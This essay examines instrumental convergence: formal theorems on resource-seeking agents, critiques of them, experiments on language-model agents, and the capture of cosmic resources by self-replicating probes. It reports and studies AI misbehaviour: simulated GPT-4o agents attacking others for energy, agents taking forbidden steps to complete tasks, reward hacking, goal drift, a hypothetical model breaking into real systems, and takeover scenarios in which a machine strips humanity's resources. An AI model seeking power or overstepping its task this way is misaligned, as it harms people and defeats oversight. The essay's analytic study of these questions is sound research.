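The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. One region can affect another only through the agent's stock of resources. A farmer in this universe could use resources from a marsh to build a barn elsewhere, but draining the marsh could never flood the barn.

The agent is indifferent to a region *H* if U_H is the same whatever state *H* is in. Anything it does in such a region is purely instrumental. A "cheap lunch" is a plan within one region that may need resources to start, but eventually returns them and produces something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. (Their formal definition is stricter than this example, because it allows no step that leaves the agent with less than it put in.) A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

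Let *u* be the best total the agent can reach in all the other regions without taking anything from *H*. Suppose that *H* offers a cheap lunch, and that with its proceeds the agent could reach a total of *V* in the other regions. Theorem 2 concerns an agent that is indifferent to *H*:

If *V* > *u*, every optimal plan takes resources from *H*.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about *H* to some extent. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of *H* can make to its utility:

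Δ = max |U_H(*s*) − U_H(*s*′)|

If *V* > *u* + Δ, every optimal plan still takes resources from *H*.

The proof compares the best case for leaving *H* alone with the worst case for exploiting it. An agent that leaves *H* alone gets at most *u* elsewhere, plus the value of *H* in its best state. An agent that exploits *H* gets *V* elsewhere, plus at least the value of *H* in its worst state. The best and worst states differ in value by Δ, so if *V* exceeds *u* by more than Δ, exploiting *H* is better for the agent even if it leaves *H* in its worst state. For example, a farmer who would give up at most five sacks of grain for the sake of the herons will drain their marsh if doing so yields six more.

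Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (burnt). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It values 1s, possibly more in some regions than in others.

Suppose region *A* starts as 0000 and each 1 there is worth 1. Region *H* starts as 1111, and each 1 there is worth *w*. The agent starts with no energy.

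If it leaves *H* alone, it must get its energy from *A*, so it burns two bits there to flip the other two to 1, for a total of 2 + 4*w*. If it burns all of *H* instead, it gets four units of energy and flips every bit in *A* to 1, for a total of 4. It can also burn two bits in *H* and one in *A*, which gives it enough energy to set the other three bits in *A* to 1 and leaves two bits in *H*.

| Bits burnt in *H* | *A* ends as | *H* ends as | Total | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.6 |
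|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11XX | 1111 | 2 + 4*w* | 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Two | 111X | 11XX | 3 + 2*w* | 3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Four | 1111 | XXXX | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent strips *H* if 4 > 2 + 4*w*, that is, if *w* is below 0.5, and spares it if *w* is above 0.5. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, since *u* is 2, *V* is 4 and Δ is 4*w*. The threshold is 0.5 because the agent could get two 1s in *A* without help, so it gains only two more by using up four bits in *H*.

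An agent with *w* at 0.4 would, other things being equal, rather keep the 1s in *H*, but it still burns all of them. The compromise in the middle row is never strictly the best plan. The agent takes everything when *w* is 0.49 and nothing when *w* is 0.51. The change is abrupt because every 1 in *A* counts equally. If the third and fourth were worth less than the first two, the agent might stop halfway.

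An agent that cares about *H* may also change it. Let *H* start as 0000, like *A*. If *w* is below 1, the agent burns all of *H* to fill *A* with 1s. If *w* is above 1, it burns all of *A* to fill *H* with 1s. *H* changes whatever the value of *w*, so anyone living there who prefers zeros is worse off. Theorems 2 and 3 do not cover the case where *w* is above 1, because the agent puts resources into *H* instead of taking them out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think people would be in much the same position, since human preferences are complicated and a powerful agent would push the world to whatever extreme its own goal favoured. They conclude that designers should either avoid building maximisers or give them goals that reflect what people value.

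They acknowledge that the model leaves a lot out. No real machine could maximise exactly, because it would have to be more or less omniscient. Their agent is also outside the universe it acts on, whereas a real machine would have to occupy one of the regions. Because the agent has no hardware in any region that could break down, they can represent its death only by adding a special rule.

### Whether abundance or trade would protect people

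The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that abundance elsewhere gives an agent no reason to spare the Earth. In their model, an agent that can collect sunlight in the asteroid belt will do so and also strip the Earth, unless stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields.

They doubt that it would require more resources. Each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, or roughly three kilowatt-hours. The living matter on an average square metre holds on the order of 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, about as much as three litres of petrol. Ten days of sunlight would provide as much energy as everything that grows there, so an agent with a long future would care much more about the ground than about what lives on it. Although it would have no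 need to burn the herons for fuel, covering the marsh with solar panels would still eliminate them.

This is a good reply to Tipler, though the model makes replying to him look easier than it is. The agent in the model acts in every region at every step, so it never has to choose where to send its machines first. A real agent might gain more by sending them to asteroids for a long time. But that would only postpone the problem, and a machine built on Earth would have Earth's resources closest to hand.

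Other critics expect trade to protect people. J. Storrs Hall, who writes on AI and nanotechnology, argued that powerful machines would behave ethically in order to gain from exchange. The AI researcher Mark Waser called ethics an attractor, meaning a pattern towards which intelligent behaviour tends. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent would trade, but only while it gained more from trade than from force. They think Waser is right about machines that are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But in their view, a machine that could rearrange the human region without people being able to prevent it would do so if it gained more that way. Bostrom makes the same point with a machine that calculates decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people while that produced more decimals, but it would destroy people as soon as it expected to produce more by doing so.

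Much then depends on the cases in between, where a machine might win a conflict but could not be sure of it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the drives are less threatening in these cases than the analysis of very powerful machines suggests. Such a machine is less likely to succeed if it attacks, so it has less motive to attack. It would compare the utility it expects from conflict with the utility it expects from cooperation. Say that a machine would gain 100 by seizing what people have, nothing by trying and failing, and 40 by trading. It should attack only if it puts its chance of success above 40 per cent. If people offered terms worth 70, that threshold would rise to 70 per cent. Whether such a machine attacks therefore depends on what people are willing to offer as well as on the goal its designers gave it.

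People could also make seizure less rewarding. In 2007, Omohundro suggested a method he called energy encryption. A weaker agent scrambles its free energy so that only it can unscramble it, and destroys the key if a stronger agent takes over. The stronger agent then has more to gain from trade than from conquest. Nobody can encrypt the sunlight falling on a field, so the method might protect what people store but would not protect the land they live on.

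## Whether the argument holds for real and possible agents

A machine would weigh robbery against trade only if it already wanted more than it had. Some critics argue that an agent can meet most goals with modest resources and then stop. Others accept that resources are useful but deny that we can predict from this what an agent will do, and a few deny that a computer program has goals at all. Researchers have also begun to test AI systems that act with some independence, so the dispute is now partly about evidence.

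### Goals that an agent can meet

Bostrom argued that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might keep checking its count forever, even though it seems able to finish. His argument depends almost entirely on the condition that further checking has "no relevant cost" to the agent.

If each inspection removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, an agent already 99.9 per cent sure of its count gains 0.0009 of the value of success from one more inspection, 0.00009 from the next and 0.000009 from the one after that. If inspections use no resources, the agent never stops. If each uses resources worth 0.00001 of the value of success, it stops after two. If they are worth one billionth, it stops after six. Any fixed use of resources, however small, eventually ends the checking.

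However, the resources used in checking give the agent a reason to stop only if using them lowers its own utility. An agent that values only paperclips loses nothing by burning a forest to power a better microscope, though the forest's owner loses a great deal. A human clerk who has counted twice wants to stop and go home. A machine's designers would have to give it an equivalent reason to stop, such as a deadline or a penalty for using energy, and they would have to word it carefully. If the penalty covered only the energy the agent used itself, the agent could get another machine to do the checking.

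Designers could instead make the agent accept any plan that is at least 99 per cent likely to produce the paperclips, an approach economists call satisficing. A satisficing agent has no reason to seize a factory, but also no reason to avoid doing so, since that plan may meet the threshold as easily as one that uses a bench and some wire.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, suggests that a "paperclip stabilizer", which keeps a quantity near a target much as a body regulates its temperature, is perhaps less threatening than a maximiser. The hedge is warranted, because an agent that wants to keep its stock at 32 paperclips for a million years could still benefit from guards, spare parts and thick walls. A limited goal reliably restrains an agent only if further effort also has a downside for the agent.

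### From useful to pursued

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, both object that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that resources would help an agent reach its goals with the claim that the agent will try to get them. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is not trying to make that much, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by hoarding resources on the way.

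A common reply is that acquisition would cost a superintelligent machine very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the cost low is guessing at the machine's desires. Gallow's answer goes too far, since a more capable agent may need less time and energy to get the same resources, whatever it wants. But an agent sent to fetch milk would still deliver it late if it acquired resources first.

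Thorstad adds a third claim, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower people if they succeeded. The danger to humanity depends on this claim. Omohundro's chess robot has no goal besides chess, but an agent with other concerns may limit how it pursues resources. Thorstad, for example, hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

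Benson-Tilsen and Soares seem to have an answer, since their agent strips a region it cares about whenever it gains enough elsewhere. Thorstad replies that, in their model, the designers can decide how much the agent cares. If they give the human region a large weight, the agent will move resources into it. They could also have the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability.

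These remedies are harder to apply than Thorstad suggests. In the Bit Universe, an agent that gives a region a large weight fills it with 1s even if the inhabitants prefer 0s, so the weight has to be on the right thing. A maximiser that multiplies utility by an estimate will tend to pick acts for which the estimate is too favourable. Developers also train modern AI systems on examples and rewards rather than setting a weight for humanity directly, and then have to find out what the systems do. Still, Thorstad is right that none of this follows from the theorems, so anyone who thinks the remedies would fail needs a separate argument about training.

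### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved a theorem, published in 2021, about an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. In the example that Thorstad discusses, the agent can enter a room on the left or the right, or shut down for good. Each room contains several states, while the shutdown state leads only to itself. Of all the ways to distribute any given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour entering a room as favour shutting down. In this sense, most goals favour keeping options open.

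Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The agent can never leave this network and can do nothing there but count sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour Dreamland over either room. If one objects that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless.

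The same difficulty affects any argument that counts options. Suppose the farmer can leave her marsh alone, or drain it and plant one of nine crops. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, the chance that she drains the marsh is nine in ten. But the undrained marsh counts as one outcome only because of how we described it. It offers ducks, eels, reeds and winter skating, and the odds change if we count these as separate outcomes.

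Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about its desires. He gives each possible world a random number for how well it would satisfy Sia. He draws the numbers independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. He then proves that for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

This result weakens the case for instrumental convergence less than it seems to. The farmer with ten equally likely favourites is as likely to prefer the undrained marsh to barley as the reverse, yet she drains it nine times in ten. Comparing acts in pairs doesn't show whether most of the best plans start the same way. Gallow then considers larger sets of options and finds three biases.

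- Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, if the random numbers follow a normal distribution. Gallow measures this by ‖P‖ = √(Σ P(*W*)²), where P(*W*) is the probability of world *W* given the act. The measure is 1 for an act with a certain result and falls as the probability spreads over more worlds. An act that might lead almost anywhere has a middling expected utility, and middling acts are seldom the best available.
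- In many decisions, Sia tends to keep its present desires, because a later self with different desires might choose something the present one likes less.
- Sia tends to choose acts that lead to more choices. If it can take a prize today or wait for one of four others, waiting is best for four-fifths of its possible desires.

Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, or even towards staying alive. If Sia, an agent with random desires, can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again, it is more likely to play, because more of its possible plans begin that way. Gallow also warns that a choice can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked to name a number up to a billion favour round numbers, but hardly anyone will say exactly 500,000,000.

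In a reply to critics, Gallow says that they should object to his way of spreading probability over desires. This is a serious objection because Sia can care about every detail of how a result comes about, and the value of each detail is independent of the others. An agent like that might love calculating pi in one building and hate calculating it next door. But people give machines goals that concern only a few features of the world. An agent that doesn't care where it calculates can use any building, and this indifference is a large part of why general resources are useful.

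In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent that cares only about final outcomes and moves through a tree of choices and chance events. At each point, the agent can bring about any of a set of "lotteries", each of which gives a probability to every outcome. Tarsney equates more power with a larger set of lotteries and considers four meanings of "larger". He draws the agent's utility function at random, without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling out any range of utilities, and leaves aside agents that value all outcomes equally. He proves the following about a choice between two positions.

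| Position A gives more power than position B if | A random agent |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others | Is more likely to choose A, but might not |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers a copy of B's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and others | Is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| A extends such a relabelled copy in every direction | Is more likely to choose A, but might not |

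The second row is closest to Omohundro's drive. If money or energy helps with every goal alike, a random agent will take it and will accept a small enough risk to get it. Tarsney calls this link to real resources somewhat tenuous, because few resources help with literally everything. Gallow had complained that power gained without giving anything up is useful only in the way that birthday candles gained on those terms are. Tarsney also concedes that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so these relations seldom rank an agent's actual options.

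Tarsney's fifth result is that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents will choose. For example, suppose a field will produce wheat, barley, oats or rye, and a farmer can use one of two tools. The first lets her rule out any one crop and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets her raise the chance of any one crop to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. A farmer who is happy with anything but rye gets an expected utility of 1 from the first tool and 5/6 from the second. A farmer who wants only wheat gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second, so which tool gives more power depends on what the farmer wants.

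The ranking problem matters less for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no position is better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the convergence thesis to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of such power, unless they expect to do very well without it or to suffer badly for seeking it. The thesis may predict rather little in a world with many other agents, where seeking power is risky and can deprive an agent of a quiet life. So the argument is strongest for something like Bostrom's singleton, which nobody has built, and weaker for the systems people can study now.

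An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever another suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. An agent has to take power from others only when they want something different and will not give way.

### Whether machines have goals

The theorems assume that the agent has goals. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post by the European research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, denies that existing programs do. It argues that the goal of winning at chess belongs to the people who write a chess program. Even if we loosely say that the program has this goal, the goal has meaning only within the positions and moves the program can search. Robbing a bank is not a chess move, so the program would not consider it, however much computing power it had.

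This is correct about ordinary chess programs. Omohundro's robot is different because it compares possible futures of the world, and the post anticipates that reply. It argues that people who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants should not be surprised when it kills its opponent. This concedes that the danger depends on what a system can consider and do. Developers have since deliberately expanded both. A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Developers turn one into an agent by giving it tools and letting it plan towards a goal that a user states in ordinary words. If the tools include a computer connected to the internet, the agent's possible moves include robbing a bank.

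More fundamentally, Kiefer argues that digital agents have no motivation of their own. In his view, living things generate their own actions by harnessing the random fluctuations of the matter they are made of, while a digital computer works only by suppressing such fluctuations. He thinks this lack of motivation makes digital agents less likely to become successful schemers spontaneously, and he connects it with "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it registers no mess. Kiefer thinks such a system has no possible reason to do anything else.

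But Kiefer also grants that a system trained to predict its next input could in theory learn to seize resources to make its inputs easier to predict. This supports most of Omohundro's argument, which concerns the actions a system selects. A system can select actions by their scores without wanting anything, and those actions, such as robbing a bank, can still harm people.

A better reason for doubt is that an intelligent system might not maximise anything consistently. Omohundro expected competent machines to become expected-utility maximisers because agents that aren't waste resources. Tarsney assumes maximisation but is sceptical of arguments that competence requires it. He also assumes that the agent is certain its goals won't change. Stockpiling for a distant purpose makes sense only if the agent will still have that purpose later. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*,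 Arike, Donoway and colleagues worry that agents working unsupervised for long periods may gradually drift from the goals people assign them. Such drift is a safety problem, as they say, but it could also interrupt a long effort to accumulate resources.

Bostrom would expect an intelligent agent to prevent its goals from drifting, since it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them. Gallow's model partly supports him. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, even a perfectly rational machine might abandon the goal it was gathering resources for.

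### What trained systems do

The most direct test of resource gathering among these studies used a simulated world. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay still, gains 50 by stepping on an energy source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions described these rules but did not give the agents a goal of surviving.

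In the harshest condition, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and two of Google's Gemini models attacked in half of them. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. Every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six.

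When Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent. They suggest that its earlier attacks may reflect a real survival instinct rather than game-playing. An equally good explanation is that the model continues whatever kind of story its prompt suggests, and stories about starvation often include a killing. The instructions also said that an agent could kill others "to get their energy". The experiment does not support the claim that larger models are more aggressive either, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Masumori and Ikegami count among the larger models, never attacked.

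In another experiment, researchers told agents to fetch treasure. Most models always went when the path was safe, but when a lethal poison zone lay in the way, four of the eight complied in only a third of trials. The agents that did enter the poison got only about half as far as agents on the safe path, so they seem to have died before reaching the treasure. Agents that turned back may have given up no chance of completing the task. Their refusal may therefore fit Bostrom's prediction that machines will preserve themselves for the sake of the task, even though it looks like self-preservation overriding the task.

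The trials with abundant energy are more informative about whether an agent would go on acquiring resources when it has plenty, because killing when starving does not show that. In a world with two rich patches of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Masumori and Ikegami quote one agent that had 343 units of energy and ten energy sources in view. It wrote that it was prioritising "systematic energy accumulation" and then stayed where it was.

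Masumori and Ikegami attribute the survival behaviour to the models' training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. Bostrom distinguished two ways to predict a machine's behaviour, one based on convergent reasons and the other on what the machine inherits from a human template. He had copies of human brains in mind, but a model trained on human text is a looser case of such inheritance. If Masumori and Ikegami are right, their agents' behaviour is evidence about what people have written, and only indirectly about what follows from having a goal.

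Other researchers ask models questions and grade the answers. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) describes InstrumentalEval, a test with six groups of tasks based on the classic drives. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.5 or higher count as instrumental. The paper treats convergence as a conditional thesis, on which goals make such behaviour useful only under some conditions. The test has a weakness, because a model can describe seizing resources without being disposed to do so.

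*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) used the same test on smaller and larger versions of a model. Adding a short text that encouraged or discouraged instrumental behaviour changed the rate of that behaviour by up to 78.87 percentage points. Omohundro allowed that designers could counteract a drive, and the discouraging text did suppress the behaviour. But the encouraging text produced it, so the test may measure obedience more than any persistent drive. Among models trained to follow instructions, the larger one had a lower rate, 2.82 per cent against 4.23. These figures are consistent with a test of 71 questions, in which case the difference is a single answer.

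*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested ten models on seven tasks, with several variants of each task and three repeats of each variant. Instrumental behaviour appeared in about 5 per cent of runs overall: 57 of 336 for two Gemini models and 29 of 1,344 for the other eight. The difference between the groups is 14.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.4 to 28.4 after allowing for the small number of tasks and models. The variants with the largest effects changed whether the behaviour was necessary, permitted or useful. This is roughly what one would expect of agents that take a forbidden step to finish a job, and it is little evidence that they seek resources the job does not need.

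Training can shift such tendencies. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for some outcomes, and it comes to act in ways that earn more reward. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, used it to maximise a model's payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent. It also became more selfish in tests that the reward didn't cover, including one in which a player decides how much money to give away. But the experimenters chose to reward a high payoff, and the result doesn't show that a different reward would have made the model selfish.

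Evidence from outside the laboratory would be harder to interpret. Suppose testers ask a model to break into computers and tell it that everything it can reach is a simulation, but accidentally connect it to the internet. The model ignores signs that its surroundings are real and breaks into a company's system.

Such a case would support part of Omohundro's argument, since the model would have pursued a goal at the expense of people the goal did not mention. It would be weaker evidence of a drive to acquire resources, because the testers had asked for break-ins, which made access part of the task rather than something the model sought for general use. A reckless agent and one that accumulates resources might both break into the same computer, but only the second would try to keep its access after the task, or look for more computers, because they might help with whatever it does next.

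## Expansion into space and the capture of cosmic resources

A machine that kept collecting computers in case they proved useful would eventually use up Earth's resources. Bostrom thinks many such machines would have reason to expand into space, because launching a single von Neumann probe could bring in almost all the resources beyond Earth. A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds, so the machine would have to build only the first one. After 38 doublings, there would be enough probes for each of the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars.

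A one-off launch can also make star systems worth collecting even if none of them would justify the launch by itself. Suppose a launch uses up resources worth 1 to the agent, the first star system adds 0.6, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The gains add up to almost 1.2, so the agent launches. If the first system added only 0.4, the total would never reach 1 and the agent would stay at home. This is how Bostrom can expect even an agent that cares only about its home planet to harvest matter from distant systems for computers and defences, provided that those systems are uninhabited.

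An agent that cares less about the distant future might seem sure to stop eventually. Suppose it discounts at a steady rate *r*, so that a gain *t* years away counts for only e^(−*rt*) of its full value. Since nothing outruns light, the agent's holdings can grow no faster than the volume of an expanding sphere, and an exponential discount shrinks the value of new gains faster than that. Bostrom replies that the discount also shrinks the resources the agent must give up. If a probe launched in year *t* uses up *C* and brings in *B* after a journey of *d* years, the launch is worth this much today:

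e^(−*rt*) × (*B* × e^(−*rd*) − *C*)

The launch date *t* affects the size of this value but not whether it is positive. An agent with reason to send a probe this year will therefore have reason to send a similar one in a hundred million years.

The reply holds only for short journeys. Bostrom mentions that the two discounts differ by a constant factor, which in the formula is e^(−*rd*). At a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year journey to a neighbouring star reduces the gain by 1 per cent. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take about five million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, and the same rate would reduce the gain to almost nothing. An agent with this discount rate might therefore expand throughout the Milky Way but not beyond it.

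Bostrom also lists reasons why a singleton might not develop a technology, and they apply to probes too. It might foresee no use for them or decide they aren't worth the resources. It might have a final goal that forbids them, or it might have promised not to build them. It might also doubt its own stability, much as a world government might avoid inventing weapons that rebels could use. Any agent about to send self-copying machines beyond its reach should take this last concern seriously.

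### Six hours of sunlight

Bostrom's argument presupposes that somebody could build the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation not far beyond ours might send one to every galaxy it could ever reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature and automate anything they can do. A one-gram acorn can grow into an oak, so they allow 30 grams for a "replicator" that lands on an asteroid, mines it and copies itself. Their upper limit is 500 tons, the weight of a self-copying machine that Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

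The energy would come from the sun, captured by solar collectors built from Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They use a tenth of the power to launch material into space, and the rest is used to process the material or is lost. Half the planet's material becomes collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining and the production of more collectors. On these assumptions, the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, most of it in the last four years, and leave a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the sun.

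Magnetic guns would then fire the probes, so each would carry only the fuel it needs to brake on arrival. Better fuel allows a faster launch, and a faster probe can reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

| Fuel for braking | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
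|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times assume that the whole swarm works on nothing else. In the fusion case, two probes go to each galaxy, or 1.52 billion in all, and each needs 8.99 × 10²⁰ joules. The sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the swarm captures a third and the guns waste half:

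(1.52 × 10⁹ × 8.99 × 10²⁰) / (3.8 × 10²⁶ × 1/3 × 1/2) ≈ 21,600 seconds

This is the six hours in the paper's title. The figure depends heavily on the 30-gram replicator, and the acorn is weak support for that, because an acorn grows in air, water and soil that other organisms have prepared. The broader conclusion holds even if the replicator is much heavier, since even 11,400 years is short compared with the billions of years the probes would spend travelling.

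Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes must be launched at that speed for one to reach the farthest galaxies, and they allow for 40. But the number needed rises exponentially with the density of the dust. With ten times as many large grains, it would rise from 31 to roughly 700 trillion, and they concede that travel beyond our local group of galaxies would then become problematic. By their formula, this seems too pessimistic for slower probes, which need fewer than two launches per galaxy at the assumed density and so fewer than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, at ten times that density.

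Sandberg revisited the calculation in *Space races* (2018). A coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it as the universe expands. If a probe launched at half the speed of light stops every billion years to gather energy and relaunch, it gets 86 per cent farther than one that coasts, and so can reach more than six times the volume of space. Sandberg also cites newer evidence that large dust grains may be more common than astronomers had thought.

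*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers it unlikely that a planet such as Mercury would be dismantled and proposes mining asteroids instead. Its author reran the 2013 model and expects a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years, but has not published the new calculation and calls the range a subjective opinion. One reader objected that today's research on space mining is as far from a self-copying factory as a medieval blacksmith was from a gigafactory. This is a strong objection to the timeline, but it matters much less to Bostrom's argument, which would hold even after a delay of ten thousand years.

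### Selection at the frontier

Bostrom's agent expands because expansion helps it achieve its goals. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked instead which colonists would occupy the frontier after a very long time, whatever most of them had wanted at the start. He assumed that colonists have different aims, that each colony decides for itself, and that nobody can enforce claims to empty star systems, so whoever lands first gets them.

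Suppose a colony launches 1,000 "seeds" and one in a hundred survives to found another colony. It has ten successors. A more impatient colony launches earlier, when it can afford only 500 seeds, and has five successors, but they are slightly ahead. Their successors can make the same trade again. It stops paying only when each colony launches so early, or spends so much on speed, that a single seed survives on average. Colonists who hurried more than that would die out. Hanson writes this limit as

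*G* = *N* / *A* = 1

where *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive. The frontier therefore ends up with colonists who turn what they find into travel and barely replace themselves. The rest may have preferred to settle down and farm, and many of them may have done so, but they are no longer at the frontier.

In Hanson's model, very few colonists stay far behind the leading edge, and those who do hurry to catch up. He predicts large quiet regions full of unused resources, so the fastest expanders could claim most of space and leave much of it idle.

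Armstrong and Sandberg answer that selection needs many generations to work, and their scheme has very few. If probes fly straight to distant galaxies, at most two steps separate the original culture from any of its colonies. Sandberg's refuelling stops, at one every billion years, add only a few generations. *Relativistic Colonization*, a blog post that proposes a more efficient version of their method, is closer to Hanson's picture. The disagreement is partly about engineering, because shorter hops give selection more generations in which to work.

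Competition can still push rivals to acquire more even if their goals stay the same. Sandberg imagines two groups racing to a destination 200 light years away. One has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and sets off at once at 83 per cent of the speed of light, arriving in about 240 years. The poorer group could reach only 55 per cent of the speed of light and would need about 360 years. But if it first seizes nearby stars and uses their energy to travel faster, it can arrive after 214 years. The richer group could have done the same, and Sandberg calls its haste a major mistake. He doubts that such races would waste much, because the energy needed for speed is small compared with the space it opens up. The exception is when rivals have reached the highest practical speed, because each might then launch extra probes to improve its chances.

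In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. If they coordinate across the whole frontier, they can decide how fast it moves, but if they coordinate only locally, as animals do, competition determines its speed.

### The empty sky

If capable agents tend to expand, we might expect to see some that already have. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.57 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. If those galaxies had contained 1,000 civilisations able to launch probes, each with a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that none did would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Either such civilisations are very rare, or they almost never expand, or we have failed to notice them.

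The calculation leaves out a selection effect, which is that observers like us did not evolve where expanding civilisations arrived early. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) builds a model on this effect. It defines "loud" civilisations as those that spread fast, last long and visibly change the regions they hold. The model's three parameters are how often such civilisations appear, how fast they spread, and how many improbable evolutionary steps lead from dead matter to one of them.

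With *n* such steps, the chance that life completes them all within a time *T* grows as *T*ⁿ. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as a cautious middle estimate for *n*, which gives a planet that stays habitable ten times as long a million times the chance. Many stars will far outlast the sun, so most civilisations should appear long after ours, and humanity looks strangely early. Hanson and colleagues propose that this is because loud civilisations will later fill the universe, leaving newcomers nowhere empty to evolve. They infer from our seeing none that these civilisations spread at a large fraction of the speed of light, so their light gives little warning before they arrive. They estimate that loud civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

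Those figures are bold given that they rest largely on the date of our own appearance, which Hanson and colleagues treat as typical of when loud civilisations begin. A simpler competing explanation is that planets around long-lived stars are poor places for complex life. The model also assumes expansion, so it cannot be used to show that having goals leads to expansion.

Hanson and colleagues suppose that loud civilisations, which expand, grow out of quiet ones, which last a million years on average. For our galaxy to have held even one other quiet civilisation at any time, the chance of a quiet one turning loud must be below roughly one in 10,000, so something must nearly always stop the expansion. If nearly every advanced agent expands instead, we should expect the galaxy to have been empty of other civilisations all along.

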